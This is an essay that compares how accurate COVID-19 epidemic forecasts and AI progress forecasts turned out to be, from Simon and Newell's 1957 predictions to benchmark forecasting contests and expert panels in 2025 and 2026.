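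Changed behaviour, much of it in response to official advice, is the best-supported explanation for spring 2020, because there is direct evidence that people reduced their contacts. Differences in how much contact people had, or prior immunity, may explain part of the rest. Swedes changed their behaviour even without a lockdown, so the roughly 75,000 deaths that Report 9's assumptions give for a population of 10.3 million were never a realistic forecast of what would happen there without one.

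### How the other Swedish models did

In *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* (2022), Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues reviewed the models published in 2020. Of 52 studies that met their initial criteria, only 12 passed their full review for relevance and risk of bias. They added four reports from the Public Health Agency because those had influenced policy. They then compared the forecasts of deaths and intensive-care patients with what happened, using the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the miss as a percentage of the actual number.

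Their abstract says that four studies had errors under 20%, but their detailed results show only two, with errors of 14% and 18%. The other two had errors of 22% and 23%, which they rate as acceptable.

Even these successes are less impressive than they look. The studies with errors of 14% and 22% were two versions of the same model of intensive care. The version with the 14% error used data up to the end of May, after the peak, so most of the period it covered had already passed. The study with an 18% error, by Bryant and Elofsson, forecast deaths using little past data relative to the length of its forecast. It also used data on people's movements, which fits the view that other models lacked information about behaviour, though one success could be luck.

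Some errors were much larger. Gardner and colleagues' forecast of intensive-care patients in Stockholm had an average error of 868%, or nearly ten times the actual number. The Public Health Agency, which opposed a lockdown, also published estimates that were far too high, with errors of between 224% and 346% in its three reports.

Gerlee and colleagues think one reason for the poor results is that many modellers were exploring scenarios but presented them as predictions. One study that aimed to create scenarios used "predict" or "prediction" 16 times. A policymaker who reads that a model predicts 96,000 deaths will reasonably take that as the likely outcome. The modellers are partly to blame for this misunderstanding, even if they later say the figure was only a scenario.

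Later research did little to fix this. Saxne Jöud, Thorén and colleagues (2026), in *Computational forecasting using Swedish data in the vaccination phase*, screened 2,034 papers on 2021 and 2022 and found six that met their standards. None of the six compared a forecast made in advance with the outcome.

### A hundred thousand cases a day

England was due to lift most of its remaining restrictions on 19 July 2021. The day before, Ferguson told the BBC that the UK would almost inevitably reach 100,000 cases a day, and might reach twice that. By then most adults had been vaccinated, but the Delta variant was spreading quickly and the UK was already reporting about 50,000 cases a day.

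Cases began to fall within days. The weekly average peaked at about 47,000 a day and had roughly halved by early August. Daily cases did not pass 100,000 until 22 December, after the Omicron variant had arrived. Ferguson was talking about the summer wave, before anyone had discovered Omicron, but he gave no deadline, so a generous reader could say he was right in the end. If "almost inevitably" meant 95%, his forecast for the summer wave has a Brier score of 0.90.

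This was a real forecast. The 510,000 figure had depended on a condition that failed, but this time the government lifted the restrictions as planned. The forecast can't have been self-defeating, since infections had probably stopped rising by the time Ferguson spoke. He later suggested that the European football championship had increased contacts, which then dropped when it ended on 11 July. Schools also closed for the summer, and a phone app was telling hundreds of thousands of people a week to isolate. He could have known about all three in advance, but not how large their effects would be. His forecast of 1,000 hospital admissions a day was much better, as daily admissions rose above 900 that month.

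### Forecasts checked every week

One analyst's best or worst forecast is weak evidence of how accurate epidemic forecasting is. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams in a standard format before anyone knew the outcomes, and combined them into an average called an ensemble.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored the hub's forecasts of deaths in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. About two thirds of the models beat a simple baseline which assumed that deaths would stay at their latest level. Gerlee and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, give half of 23 models. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors grew as the teams forecast further ahead, and were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week.

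Deaths are easier to forecast a few weeks ahead than cases, because most of the people who will die in that time are already infected. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that most of the hub's case models beat the baseline overall but did worst when cases were changing quickly. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew and hospitals most needed forecasts, fewer than half of the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual number of cases.

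Gerlee and colleagues cite a similar project in Germany and Poland in which some individual models beat the ensemble average. But nobody knew in advance which ones would, so a government without a long record of scores would usually do better to rely on the average.

### Did forecasting fail, or was it the wrong test?

John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner were the harshest critics of these forecasts. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, in the International Journal of Forecasting, they blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, lack of transparency and groupthink, among other causes. One of their examples was a Massachusetts General Hospital model that projected more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month if the state reopened, but Georgia recorded 896. They were especially concerned about governments that used such numbers to justify lockdowns without giving equal attention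 to the harm lockdowns do.

Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in the same journal, in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*. They argued that it makes little sense to judge the response to a pandemic by whether point forecasts came true. Deaths from epidemics have a "fat tail", meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the total. In a simple version of such a distribution, the chance that an epidemic kills more than *x* people is

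(*x*₀ / *x*)^α

where *x*₀ is the smallest epidemic counted and α determines how quickly large epidemics become rare. Taleb and Cirillo had studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and estimated that α was below 1. At that level, the average has no finite value unless something limits the size of an epidemic.

Suppose α is 0.5, the smallest epidemic kills 1,000 people and none can kill more than the world's 8 billion. Half of all epidemics then kill fewer than 4,000 people, but the average toll is about 2.8 million. A forecaster who always predicts 4,000 deaths will match the median epidemic but miss nearly all of the deaths. The average toll of past epidemics is also a poor guide, because it can stay low for centuries until one huge epidemic raises it. Taleb and colleagues concluded that governments should act early against a spreading disease, while action is still cheap, rather than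 wait for an accurate forecast.

Ioannidis and colleagues, like Taleb and colleagues, wanted forecasters to give full distributions instead of single numbers. They disagree mainly about which risks deserve precaution. Taleb and colleagues stress that an epidemic can multiply without warning, while the losses from an early response are limited. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that anyone who considers the extreme outcomes of a disease should also consider the extreme outcomes of the measures against it, including damage to health and the economy.

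Like Scott Alexander's case for cheap precautions, Taleb's argument is strongest for January and February 2020. It gives less guidance about a lockdown in its third month. By then researchers had rough estimates of the fatality rate, so the possible toll was less open-ended, and the cost of the measures was very large. Hospitals also need point forecasts, or at least narrow ranges, to decide how many beds to prepare for next week. A forecast that is ten times too high doesn't help them do that, even if the government was right to take precautions.

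Ioannidis had published a much-criticised figure of his own. In an article for the health news site STAT on 17 March 2020, he wrote that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of them died, there would be about 10,000 deaths. The country passed that total in early April and had counted more than 330,000 deaths by the end of the year. The 10,000 was conditional, like Report 9's 2.2 million, though people often quote it as his prediction. In the same article he described a pessimistic scenario with 40 million deaths worldwide, which he said he didn't believe.

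The CDC later estimated that about 83 million Americans, or a quarter of the population, had been infected by the end of 2020, which implies a fatality rate of about 0.4%. His 0.3% was fairly close to that, and most other estimates were less than half a percentage point above it. But his figure of 1% infected, which he had simply assumed, was 25 times too low. Ferguson and colleagues derived their 81% from a model, but left out the changes in behaviour that they thought likely. Neither the 1% nor the 81% was a forecast of how many people would catch the virus, though many readers took both that way.

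## Predictions about AI from the 1950s to 2020

Epidemic forecasters usually learn within weeks or months how wrong they were, but AI forecasters have often waited decades. Several of the achievements that AI forecasters predicted came about in ways they did not expect.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

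They thought they had begun to understand heuristics, the rules of thumb people use when no sure procedure exists, and had written a program that used some to find mathematical proofs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes them mentioning another program that played fair checkers and several that played rudimentary chess, but also admitting that successful examples were still very few. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who had read about their chess program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

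None of the four predictions had clearly come true by November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. It relied heavily on speed, examining about 200 million positions a second.

Chess took so long partly because the possibilities multiply so fast. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *n* moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 35ⁿ positions. That is 1.5 million for four moves and 2.3 trillion for eight. Programs can skip lines of play that can't affect the choice, which at best reduces the total to its square root. Looking one move further then takes about six times as much computing, or roughly five years of progress if computers double in speed every two years. Simon and Newell expected heuristics to make most of this search unnecessary.

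By 2026 computers had long been far better than people at chess, and AI systems could compose music and prove new theorems. Simon and Newell were wrong mainly about the date, except in psychology, where most theories still aren't computer programs.

Simon made a bolder claim, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the claim to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon distinguished what machines could do from what they could do economically. He expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. The claim about capability was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong in 2026, especially for manual work, but his guess about which jobs would be hardest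 to automate has held up much better.

Other pioneers were similarly optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. A widely quoted prediction by Marvin Minsky is less reliably sourced. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. Muehlhauser found other errors in the article, which also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong.

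The field as a whole was less optimistic than these quotations suggest, at least by 1972. In a survey that year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that.

### What Dreyfus got right

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess, although Simon and Newell's deadline was only two years away. He argued that good players focus on the promising part of the board without listing the alternatives, while a computer that has to list them soon has too many to examine.

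He applied the same reasoning to language and vision. People use context to understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects, but they aren't aware of how they do it, so he doubted that programmers could write down the rules. He also noticed that AI research repeatedly went from an early success to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh call much of Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Decent chess programs were a long way off, the optimism of 1965 faded, and hand-written rules failed for decades to handle ambiguity and context. But Dreyfus also suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent ones. He thought progress would eventually need machines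 that weren't digital.

Within about two years, MacHack, a program written at MIT, beat Dreyfus at chess. He later said he had been describing the programs of the time and had never called better ones impossible. Muehlhauser notes that when Dreyfus wrote "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with the rule-based methods of the 1960s. On that reading, he was largely right about language and vision, because the systems that now handle them learn from data. But those systems still run on digital computers, so his broader claim was wrong. He had a good argument against one method and extended it to all of them, as Rutherford may have done with atomic energy. In chess, even the narrower argument eventually failed, because Deep Blue won largely by listing alternatives.

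It is hard to say whether people in 1965 should have believed Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues think they had good reasons not to, since he was an outsider contradicting experts who had built working machines. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus's report persuasive at the time, but he can't be sure because he knows how things turned out.

At least one insider, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similar doubts. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has a simple function. That describes today's neural networks fairly well, although they run on conventional chips. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from neural networks within "the next decade or two".

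### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published with replies from specialists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). John McCarthy notes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers.

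Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw clear aims and some respectable progress in two of them, practical automation and computer models of the brain. He did not see a good case for the third, "Building Robots", which was supposed to connect the other two. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon "Building Robots". One reason was the "combinatorial explosion", the multiplication of possibilities that slowed chess programs and made general problem-solving methods impractical.

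He described the state of research well. Machines could read printed characters, but speech recognition and translation had been very disappointing, and useful versions of both took decades more. Muehlhauser found that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had also begun to realise how hard the problem was.

Lighthill's forecast was much worse than his description. Researchers had not abandoned general AI by the late 1990s, and in 2026 closely related neural networks recognise speech, translate and analyse images, tasks he had seen no good grounds for treating as one field. His argument about the combinatorial explosion was sound for programs that search through possibilities, but much less so for programs that learn from examples which possibilities are worth considering.

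The report also affected what it predicted. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. A forecast that a field will decline can be partly self-fulfilling if the field's main funder believes it. But American researchers ran into the same technical difficulties, so the cuts don't explain the slow progress of the 1970s.

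### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, found 95 published predictions from 1950 to 2012 that gave dates for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even when those after 2100 were excluded. More than a third were 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, which is soon enough to seem important but late enough to be hard to check during a career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this idea, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's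 expected life.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for AI. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding was based on a mistake, and both men agreed. Their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They seem to have used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgement or a non-expert's reliance on experts. As a result, I. J. Good and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

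Armstrong then compared four groups again, including researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth:

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

For predictions made since 2000, *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' optimism may reflect who chose the field, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Neither date has arrived, so the data can't yet show which group is more accurate.

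The sample is also small and unrepresentative. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions after corrections, including the removal of duplicates and survey results, and the recent ones include only six by futurists and six by "others". Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 came from early AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, or one blogger's interviews, and that the people who searched for the predictions had ties to those futurists. About 1,300 public predictions existed by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

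Most of the 65 predictions were made within a single twenty-year period, so they are weak evidence for the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The six made before 1980 seem unusually optimistic. All six predicted AI sooner than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

People who make public predictions may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2022, and a 50% chance by 2040. No such machine existed in 2022, as one would expect from a 10% forecast.

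They also report a 2006 poll at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, where 41% said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said machines never would. So experts who had learned from the failures of the 1960s could be very pessimistic, though nobody yet knows whether they were wrong.

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, gave Armstrong and colleagues better material because many of its predictions were for 2009. They split these into 172 statements, which nine volunteers assessed, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 assessments, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were unclassifiable. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues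 found 42% impressive for such specific claims, but they trusted his trend model more than his judgement because he had learned so little from his failed predictions.

### Go came sooner than expected

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and there is no simple way to count who is ahead. After Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. By 2014, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone had beaten a leading professional with a four-stone head start. Coulom told Wired that year that winning without a head start would take "maybe ten years", though he added that he didn't like making predictions.

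AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

Coulom's estimate was reasonable for the methods he knew, but AlphaGo used new ones. One neural network learned from human games which moves to consider, and another learned from the program's games against itself to judge who was winning. Together they greatly reduced the search that had made Go hard for computers. By the end of 2014, two research groups had shown that networks could predict about half of experts' moves. A forecaster who revised the estimate then would have had a better chance of anticipating AlphaGo.

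The best Go programs now beat every professional in ordinary play. But in 2023 an American amateur won 14 of 15 games against a top program by using an odd strategy that another program had discovered. A system can be far better than people on average and still fail in situations that its training didn't cover, and in a hospital such failures could harm patients.

### Radiologists and the rest of their job

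Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in autumn 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. He reasoned that a computer could get far more experience with images than any doctor.

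He was partly right about the images. In 2017 a team at Stanford reported that its network, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. But doctors in such tests don't have the patient's history, which they would normally use. The next year, researchers in New York found that a similar network often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied its training images. It had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, which helps predict pneumonia if one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another.

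A program that detects pneumonia accurately does only one part of reading an X-ray. A radiologist also compares the scan with earlier ones and looks for fractures, tumours, misplaced tubes and many rarer problems. There may be few images of these rarer problems to train a program on. Someone must then decide what the finding means for the patient and take legal responsibility for the report. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, check the quality of images, talk to patients, take biopsies and teach. In a study at three hospitals, radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images.

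If AI halved the time spent on interpretation, it would save 18% of a radiologist's working time. Each radiologist could then handle about 22% more scans (1/0.82), assuming the other work per scan stayed the same. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than that. Faster and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans.

AI has begun to take over some of radiologists' work. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk, and only the riskiest got the usual two readers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers.

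Demand for radiologists has still grown. American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 training positions in 2025, and in Britain the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a shortage of about 29%. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic, which used hundreds of AI models, had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

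Hinton's ten years end in late 2026, so his technical forecast may yet come close to being right for many kinds of image. But his advice was wrong. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if students had followed it, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists during a shortage. To justify the advice, Hinton needed to forecast how many radiologists hospitals would employ, which depends on more than how accurately AI reads images.

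### Dates for driverless cars

Car companies also promised widespread use of self-driving cars by specific dates. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in high-volume commercial service by 2021. That October Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise planned to open a robotaxi service in 2019.

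All of these dates passed without the promised service or drive. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Musk reasoned that new Teslas already had the necessary cameras and computer, so only the software had to improve. Tesla has since replaced that computer several times with more powerful versions. The companies were also trying to attract investors and customers, so their dates may have been more optimistic than their engineers' private estimates.

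Impressive demonstrations of driverless cars provided little evidence that they were safe. Americans suffer roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. Driverless cars with the same death rate would cause three deaths on average in about 275 million miles, with a 5% chance of causing none. A company would therefore need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Google's cars, among the most extensively tested, had driven about 2 million miles by late 2016. Simulations and minor crashes provide evidence sooner, but nobody predicting in 2016 when driverless cars would arrive could have known how well they would handle rare dangers.

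Google's project became Waymo, which in October 2020 opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Waymo said in early 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber handles over 200 million trips a week, including deliveries, mostly with human drivers. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat.

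A 2016 forecast that the public would be able to hail a driverless taxi somewhere in America by 2021 would have been right. Ford and Musk were wrong because they promised high volumes within a few years. Waymo had a car that could drive itself in Phoenix in 2020, but it did not have a national service the next year because it has had to map and test each new area, win the acceptance of local authorities and pay for its own fleet.

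## Forecasts of AI progress since 2021 and how they scored

Few AI predictions made before 2020 came with a precise question, a deadline and a probability. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts that have all three, mostly about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, while their forecasts of how useful and profitable AI would be have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

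### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score an AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions at levels from secondary school to postgraduate study.

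The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reported that it had reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, so their ranges were wrong as well as their middle estimates. They also slightly underestimated progress on a video benchmark and overestimated it on a test of whether systems can recognise images altered to fool them.

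The MATH error depended heavily on the deadline. Google researchers announced the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasts of scores that can jump like this need a very wide range.

The misses were partly due to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his predictions, thought there was a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have contained the result without that limit, but he was 90% sure he would still have missed on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without the limit. The group gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

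Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too optimistic, and he suspects most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within his expectations. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running.

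Steinhardt graded himself on only two questions, but he had committed to his answers in advance. His reasoning was a little less accurate than his numbers. He had listed several possible improvements and expected only some to happen, but most did. He also forgot that larger models would learn from more data.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

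| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress. For the olympiad, their forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the real advantage is much smaller. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have led on MATH simply because they heard about Minerva sooner. In the first round, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, barely above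 what Minerva had just achieved.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists in climate technology also expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts in that field less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

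Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. But the no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

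The organisers found almost no correlation between how well participants forecast the near future and their views about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. However, the 38 questions covered many subjects besides AI, so they are a weak test of whether people who foresee AI progress are also good judges of its dangers.

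### Benchmarks in 2025

By 2025 some forecasters had become much better at predicting benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
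| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most of these people had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Because they already expected rapid progress, their success doesn't show that forecasters in general had improved.

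The largest underestimate was on Cybench. Some participants had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests because those scores might bring more scrutiny.

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the forecasters expected too high a score, 88%. Their error may have had more to do with faults in the benchmark than with the systems' abilities. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were holding scores down. But in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A system that wrote correct code every time might therefore have scored only about 84%, unless it had memorised the expected answers.

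People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers also learned little about whose long-run views to trust from forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of experts, including AI scientists, economists and people in industry and policy, as well as superforecasters and the public. Early results suggest that the experts are again underestimating AI progress.

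In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, already matching the forecast for 2030.

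The panel's apparent error of five years is weaker evidence about programming ability than the percentages suggest because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the previous leaders had solved one each, and three between them. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about one time in twenty. The panel should have allowed for luck, since it was forecasting the best score by any system, and when many systems take a short test, the best score is often partly due to luck.

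A second question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. On 20 April 2026 the highest estimate at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

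The experts' forecast looks like an extrapolation of an old trend. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and at that rate 1.5 hours in April would become 3.4 hours by the end of December. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which would give about 6 hours. The question remains open until the end of 2026, but the horizon had nearly reached the limit of the experts' forecast with more than seven months left. A blogger made the same mistake when forecasting METR's 50% horizon in January, and by early March thought the forecast was clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

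The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction sites.

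This doesn't settle the question, because the results are more consistent with a tie than a win. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024 and that the AI systems have since answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable over time and plans a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

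### Programmers who thought they were faster

Forecasts of how much AI helps people at work have often been too high. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites the result.

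The programmers forecast that a task that took an hour without AI would take about 46 minutes with it, but it took about 71. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR consulted were even further off, expecting AI to save nearly 40% of the time. The programmers' estimates afterwards are more worrying than their forecasts, because people who can't tell whether a tool has helped them won't learn from experience to forecast better, and surveys that ask how much time AI saves may be badly wrong.

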